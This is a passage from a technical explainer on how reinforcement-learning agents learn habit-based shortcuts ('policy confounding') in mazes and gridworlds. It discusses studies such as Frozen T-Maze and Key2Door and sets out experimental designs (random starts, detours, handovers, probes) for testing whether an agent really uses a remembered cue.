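| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 3,450 | ±1.3 points |

Doubling the number of frames from each layout hardly helps. With 50 layouts, the effective number of frames cannot exceed 500, however many the researcher collects. Collecting 10,000 frames from 500 layouts instead of 50 gives about seven times as much information.

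The formula assumes that every pair of frames from a layout is equally correlated, but neighbouring frames are usually more similar than distant ones. A simpler method is to calculate one score for each layout and find the interval from the variation between those scores. For a comparison, such as the effect of removing the blue door, the researcher can first calculate the difference within each layout, which cancels out anything that makes a layout easy or hard in both conditions.

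These calculations concern one trained agent, so adding layouts can't show whether an agent from another training run would learn the same cues. Some cues may be impossible to separate even with 500 layouts if the agent always starts in the same place.

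## How start states and habitual routes change the findings

Suppose the maze agent trains in thousands of layouts. In each one, a blue door near the start means the red box is in the left branch of the junction, and no door means it is in the right branch. The agent gets into the habit of walking along the left-hand wall after seeing the door and along the right-hand wall otherwise. By the time it reaches the junction, the nearer wall shows which way to turn, so it no longer needs to remember the door. Testing the agent in new layouts won't reveal this, because it repeats the habit in all of them, so the researcher has to put it beside the wrong wall.

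*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. The agent's routes create a correlation, here between the door and the nearer wall, that would disappear if the agent moved differently.

### Sufficient everywhere or only on the usual route

A trained network ignores some of the information it receives. Suau and colleagues call the part it keeps a state representation, Φ(s). Here s is the full state or, for an agent with a partial view, its whole history. They define two standards for a good representation:

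- A Markov representation predicts the reward and the next representation in every state and for every action. For rewards, this means R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) for all s and a.
- A π-Markov representation only has to do this in the states that the policy π visits, and for the actions that π takes there.

In the maze, knowing the present position and whether there was a door is sufficient everywhere, but the position alone is sufficient only on the agent's usual routes. In the extreme case, an agent whose policy is never to move always receives the same reward, so its representation can be empty and still be π-Markov.

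A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same inequality holds for the next representation. The left side is the reward when the agent gets into this situation by itself. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the variables in Φ directly, so the rest of the state can be anything. If the agent walks to the left-hand wall by itself, turning left always works. If a researcher puts it there regardless of the door, turning left works only half the time. Suau and colleagues prove that when a representation can leave out a necessary variable and still work on the usual routes, the policy has confounded it.

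A habit can also make an otherwise useless variable informative. If an agent always makes the same moves in a predictable world, the number of steps taken reveals its location. This is how the timer could help the Sonic agents that Song and colleagues studied.

### Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small grid where the agent can travel along an upper or a lower row, with another row between them. The agent starts at the left, where it sees a green or purple signal, and must reach the goal of the same colour at the right. It earns +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. It receives its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its input is a stack of its last ten observations, long enough to include the signal throughout a direct route. It has no recurrent memory and no first-person image.

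The habit develops in stages:

1. Early in training, the agent wanders and may reach the goals along either row. The row says nothing about the signal, so the agent has to use the signal to choose a goal.
2. The agent settles on going up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Other routes are equally short, but nothing pushes the agent to vary its route.
3. From then on, the row reveals the signal, and ignoring the signal costs nothing.
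4. As training continues on the same two routes, the network stops responding to the signal after the first move.

To check this, the researchers flipped the signal in the stack, left everything else unchanged and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a clear effect in the upper row near the goals. After 100,000 steps, it had an effect only at the start, although it was still in the agent's input.

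The test adds a patch of ice in the middle that slides the agent from the upper row to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that saw green is now in the row it associates with purple, and often goes to the wrong goal. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm improved in the icy maze at first, then got worse, while their results in the ordinary maze stayed good. The early improvement shows that the ice alone didn't make the task too hard. The agents became less able to cope with it as their routes became fixed.

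### How much the row reveals

If the two signals are equally common and the upper row always means green, the row carries 1 bit of information about the signal. Now suppose that 20% of corridor visits are starts in the upper or the lower row, chosen at random, with the signal shown there and independent of the row. The upper row then means green in 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% of visits, and the information falls to

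1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

The table also shows the average reward at the goal, before step costs, for an agent that ignores the signal and follows the row. An agent that uses the signal always gets +1.

| Visits that are random starts | Upper row means green | Information in the row | Reward for following the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit | +1.00 |
| 5% | 97.5% | 0.83 bits | +0.95 |
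| 20% | 90% | 0.53 bits | +0.80 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.19 bits | +0.50 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |

With 20% random starts, the information falls by almost half, but following the row still leads to the correct goal 90% of the time. With 5%, correcting the habit would gain the agent only 0.05 reward per episode. That may be too little for training to correct it, as it was in mazes where the cheese was rarely away from the corner.

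### Key2Door

In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from the left end of a corridor and take it to a door at the right end. In the original version, the agent sees only its location, so it has to work out from its past locations whether it has the key. It always starts near the key. Once it has learned the best route, it always has the key when it gets near the door, so it can treat being near the door as a sign that it has the key.

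The test starts the agent in the second-to-last cell, without the key. The agent should go left, fetch the key and come back. An agent that relies on location goes right, reaches the door and gets no reward.

A fresh start beside the door gives the agent a history it could never have had in training, so the failure might come from the strange input rather than the habit. But the unfamiliar start can't explain why PPO agents again did better in this test early in training than later, or why DQN agents did well throughout.

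### Which training methods keep the habit from forming

PPO learns only from experience that its current policy has just collected, while DQN learns from stored experience collected by many past policies. Suau and colleagues compared the two in ten training runs each. They also used a third grid, Diversion. The agent sees its row and column there, but it learns to ignore the row because it never leaves the top row. In the test, a diversion sign sends the agent to the bottom row.

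| Training | Frozen T-Maze test | Key2Door test | Diversion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| DQN, last 100,000 steps stored | Stays good | Stays good | Stays good |
| DQN, last 10,000 steps stored | Gets worse | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| DQN, last 10,000 steps stored, 10% random actions | Stays good | Noise doesn't help | Noise helps |
| PPO, 20% random actions | Stays good | Noise doesn't help | Noise helps |

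The size of the store matters because DQN's random exploration fell to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A store of 10,000 steps contains none of that exploration by step 30,000, while a store of 100,000 steps still contains all of it at step 100,000.

A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), helps explain why noise failed in Key2Door. It used a version with seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, in which the agent starts in cell 2 and can see whether it has the key. If random actions replace 20% of an otherwise perfect agent's moves, and there are only two moves to choose from, the agent still makes the best move 90% of the time. Walking straight to cell 6 without the key would take four wrong moves in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Noise works when a few random moves can separate the cue from the location, as in Frozen T-Maze, where two moves up or down take the agent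 from one row to the other.

The same study suggests that PPO's problem comes from a common implementation detail. PPO learns from each action's advantage over the value function's estimate for the state. The table shows the advantages of moving right in cell 6 when the value function uses only location.

| How often the agent makes the best move | Has the key in cell 6 | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
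|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent has the key more often, each case with the key affects training less, while each rare case without it affects training more. This pushes the agent to keep using the key. But most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a batch contains ten moves from cell 6, all with the key. Nine are to the right, each with an advantage of 0.006, and one is to the left, with an advantage of −0.044. Rescaling turns these into 0.33 and −3, so the cases with the key affect training over 50 times as much as they would without rescaling.

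PPO agents trained without rescaling did well in the off-route tests, but the reason is less certain. In Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on plain advantages also kept using a variety of routes, while agents trained on raw action values settled on one route for each signal. The variety of routes alone might have kept the signal useful. Suau doesn't claim that advantages guarantee a sound representation, or that the results carry over to more complex tasks.

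All these grids were built to expose the problem, and none has a first-person view. Evidence from larger systems is suggestive but less direct. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the learned model in MuZero, an agent that plans ahead, was poor at evaluating policies it hadn't been trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that two large robot models, OpenVLA and pi0, reached for an object's usual place after researchers had moved the object. These models learned from demonstrations, though, so their habits came from the demonstrators' routes instead of their own.

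### What saliency maps and probes show on a habitual route

At the end of Frozen T-Maze, even reversing the signal in the trained agent's input doesn't change its action. A saliency map of its stacked observations would therefore leave the signal blank. The map would be accurate, since the policy doesn't respond to the signal at that point, but it wouldn't show that the task doesn't require the signal or that the signal has no influence on which goal the agent reaches. If the researcher changes the signal at the start and lets the agent walk, the agent takes the other row and reaches the other goal. The signal affects which goal the agent reaches by changing the agent's location, so a map that holds the location fixed can't show this influence.

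A probe can also lead to the opposite mistake, suggesting that the agent remembers the signal when it doesn't. Suppose the agent's memory records only the row. On the usual routes, a probe trained to predict the signal from that memory will be 100% accurate, because the signal is always green in the upper row and purple in the lower. With 20% random starts, it will still be 90% accurate. The usual remedy is to compare the probe with one that receives only the location, but on the habitual routes that baseline also scores 100%, so the memory probe can't beat it, whatever the memory contains.

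The researcher needs episodes in which each signal occurs equally often in each row, and should use them both to fit the probe and to test it. A probe fitted on habitual routes may use the row even if the memory also contains the signal. It would then fail in the new episodes even though the signal is in the memory. To check for this, the researcher can test the probe on the upper row alone. If it can tell green episodes from purple ones there, it isn't using the row.

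A robot's posture can reveal a remembered cue in the same way. In a task from *T4CT* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robot sees a colour, which then disappears, and has to reach for the matching cube among five. When the cubes appear, a linear probe on the current images and the robot's state identifies the right cube no better than chance (20%). Two frames later, it is right 97% of the time, because the arm has started to move. A probe of the robot's memory at that moment could identify the right cube without finding any trace of the colour.

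The researchers also replaced a real robot's memory with one from an episode with a different colour. Under standard training, the arm went to the cube that matched the new memory in only 2 of 9 runs. Their explanation, which resembles policy confounding, is that once the arm is moving, the rest of the movement can be predicted without memory, so most of the training data do little to teach the robot to use it. This robot learned by imitation, and the training method also leaked information about the correct action.

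### Random positions and headings

The most direct remedy is to start episodes in many places and facing many directions. Mirowski and colleagues did this when training agents in mazes, and their measurements included the agent's uncertainty about its position after each jump to a new location. In a memory test, the agent must also see the cue after the researcher places it, or it will have no correct answer to remember. The agent's starting direction should also be independent of the cue, since an agent may simply set off in whichever direction it is facing.

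*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why this works. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross. It trains in four versions, each with its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, the colour always reveals the correct move, so the agent can learn "red means go down". When it trains from every position it can reach in each version, every move occurs with every colour, so the colour no longer reveals the correct move.

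Some simulators don't let researchers choose where an agent starts. Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, instead begins each training episode with pure exploration, so the agent starts the task from wherever it ends up. This improved results in new environments, including some with a first-person view in the game Doom. Adding random moves to DQN's stored experience helped less and made the value estimates less accurate.

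### Forced detours

A detour lets the agent start normally and then pushes it off its route, as the ice does. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposes a mild version for Atari games, called "sticky actions". At each step, the game may randomly repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This disrupts memorised sequences of moves, but it may not take the agent far enough from its route to separate two cues.

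A detour changes the agent's memory as well as its position. Zhang and An (2026) show how to separate these effects in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* They studied a robot model that has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 time-stamped frames, taken at even intervals from the episode. When they added two five-second pauses in which nothing happened, the model succeeded in 16 of 50 episodes, down from 47. It usually pressed the button too early.

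The researchers then repeated the pauses but kept those frames out of the memory and stopped its clock. Success returned to within three episodes of normal, so the pauses had reduced success through their effect on memory. Changing only the time stamps had an effect similar to that of the original pauses. When the clock ran at 1.5 times normal speed, the robot pressed the button early, and when it ran at half speed, the robot repeated the task too many times. The robot had learned from steadily paced demonstrations, in which elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

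The researcher could steer the maze agent from one wall to the other twice, once with the detour in its memory and once without. If the agent turns the wrong way both times, its new position is probably the cause. If it does so only when its memory includes the detour, the extra images or the extra time are more likely causes.

### Handover from another policy

Another agent can also provide the unusual start. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, 2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated bodies, then let one agent run for a while before giving control to another. To avoid hopeless starts, they took states only from the better half of the first agent's episodes, and measured how often the first agent failed when it continued from those states itself. The table shows failure rates when both agents had trained with the same algorithm from different random seeds.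 The SAC algorithm, like DQN, learns from stored experience.

| Body | PPO, same agent continues | PPO, another takes over | SAC, same agent continues | SAC, another takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Four-legged ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The first agent's low failure rates show that the starts were manageable. Each agent had its own way of holding the body, and many could not recover from another agent's posture. The ant, which is hard to tip over, had little trouble. These agents received the full state of the body and may simply have lacked practice at regaining balance, so the table doesn't identify a cue that they had learned to ignore. When Lan and colleagues started some SAC training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, failures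 after a handover fell by more than two thirds in most settings.

These agents had no memory. With a partial view, the researcher also has to decide what the new agent remembers when it takes over:

- **Reset memory.** The agent begins with an empty memory. This shows what it does on the basis of the present view alone, but a wrong turn says nothing about memory unless it sees the cue again.
- **Memory carried over.** The other policy chooses the moves while the agent's own network processes every image. The agent has then seen the door but arrives by a route it wouldn't have chosen, which is the best test of whether it uses what it saw.
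- **Memory from another episode.** The agent stands beside the left-hand wall with a memory from an episode that had no door. If it turns right, its memory has more influence than its position.

### Unreachable and unfamiliar starts

An agent may fail from an unusual start because it relies on a habit or because it cannot make sense of the start. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy could encounter it during training. A start beside the door in the follow-up version of Key2Door, with a visible "no key" signal, is reachable but rare. A start inside a wall is unreachable, and failing there is not evidence of a habit. Even a reachable start can be an unfair test if no policy could succeed from it, so the reference failure rates in the relay study are useful.

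*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that researchers can use a different policy to find reachable states that the agent rarely visits, but those states may differ from the usual ones in several ways at once. Researchers can change one thing at a time by editing the simulator, but this may produce unreachable states.

A good control is to use the same unusual start with both cues. For example, if the agent usually goes to the left-hand wall only after seeing a door, a researcher could steer it there both when it has seen a door and when it hasn't. The researcher would then do the same with the right-hand wall. The table shows three possible results.

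| Correct turns when the wall fits the cue | Correct turns when it doesn't | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | The agent uses its memory of the door |
| 95% | 8% | The agent follows the nearer wall |
| 56% | 52% | The steering disrupts the agent, so the test is uninformative |

Without the first column, the last two agents would both just look bad at the task. The second agent's 8% is more informative than 50% would be, because a merely confused agent has no reason to be wrong nearly every time.

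An agent's value estimates can help show that a start state is unfamiliar. In the relay study, SAC agents controlling the humanoid gave their own usual states an average value of about 590. When they took over from other SAC agents, the average was 305 for states from which they later succeeded and 103 for states from which they failed. The estimates overlapped considerably, so they can't replace a control.

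### A two-by-two design

Layouts and starts can each hide a shortcut, so it makes sense to vary both. The researcher trains four groups of agents, with several runs in each. "Fixed layouts" means two mazes that differ only in whether the door is there and which branch contains the box.

| | Fixed starts | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed layouts** | Route, elapsed time and familiar landmarks can all stand in for the door | Landmarks can still reveal the agent's location, and knowledge of the maze can be stored in the weights |
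| **Random layouts** | A habit such as following one wall, or counting steps, can still work | The agent has the most reason to remember the door |

The next step is to test every agent in both kinds of layout and from both kinds of start. The new starts should put the agent beside each wall equally often for every cue. The percentages below are invented examples of how often an agent turns correctly at the junction, where guessing would give 50%.

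| Training layouts, usual start | Training layouts, new starts | Held-out layouts, usual start | Held-out layouts, new starts | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | The agent uses the door wherever it starts |
| 95% | 52% | 93% | 51% | It has a habit that works in any layout from the usual start |
| 95% | 94% | 51% | 50% | It relies on something specific to the training layouts |
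| 95% | 52% | 51% | 50% | It has memorised routes through the training layouts |
| 95% | 91% | 90% | 54% | It has two substitutes for the door and fails only when it loses both |

All four tests are needed to catch the last pattern, because this agent would look reliable if you changed only the layout or only the start. In the fourth pattern, the agent might also fail because anything unfamiliar disrupts it, so the control with matching walls is still necessary.

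Comparing the groups then shows which kind of training variety made the difference. Among agents trained with random layouts, if those with fixed starts show the second pattern and those with random starts show the first, then varied starts broke the habit. If both groups show the second pattern, the random starts may have been too few or too similar, much as random moves were too weak in Key2Door.

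Dhiman and colleagues came close to this design with their first-person agent. They varied the start, the goal and the map, but tested only five of the eight possible combinations. Their agents trained on random maps always had random starts and goals, so the results can't show how fixed starts would have affected those agents. They also made gradient saliency maps for an agent trained on one map and an agent trained on 1,000. Both saliency maps mostly highlighted a thin band in the middle of the image, even though the two agents had very different abilities. Similar saliency maps are therefore weak evidence that two agents have learned the same thing.

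Even when layouts and starting positions are random, agents may use elapsed time in place of other information. In *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026), agents saw a 5 × 5 patch of a small grid and had to pick up a red ball within 32 steps. The walls, objects and starting position varied from map to map. On new maps, agents with a recurrent memory succeeded 95.0% of the time, compared with 65.1% for memoryless agents of the same size. But memoryless agents that also received the number of steps taken succeeded 91.7% of the time.

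Most of the apparent benefit of memory therefore came from tracking elapsed time. This probably helped because the reward shrank with each step, so knowing the time made the value estimates more accurate during training, although Reveron-Fonseca didn't test a reward that doesn't depend on time. A linear probe predicted the step number from the trained memory with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.52 for an untrained one. A memoryless agent that receives the step number would be a useful fifth group in the two-by-two design. Starting some episodes with a pause of random length would also make elapsed time a less reliable guide to location.
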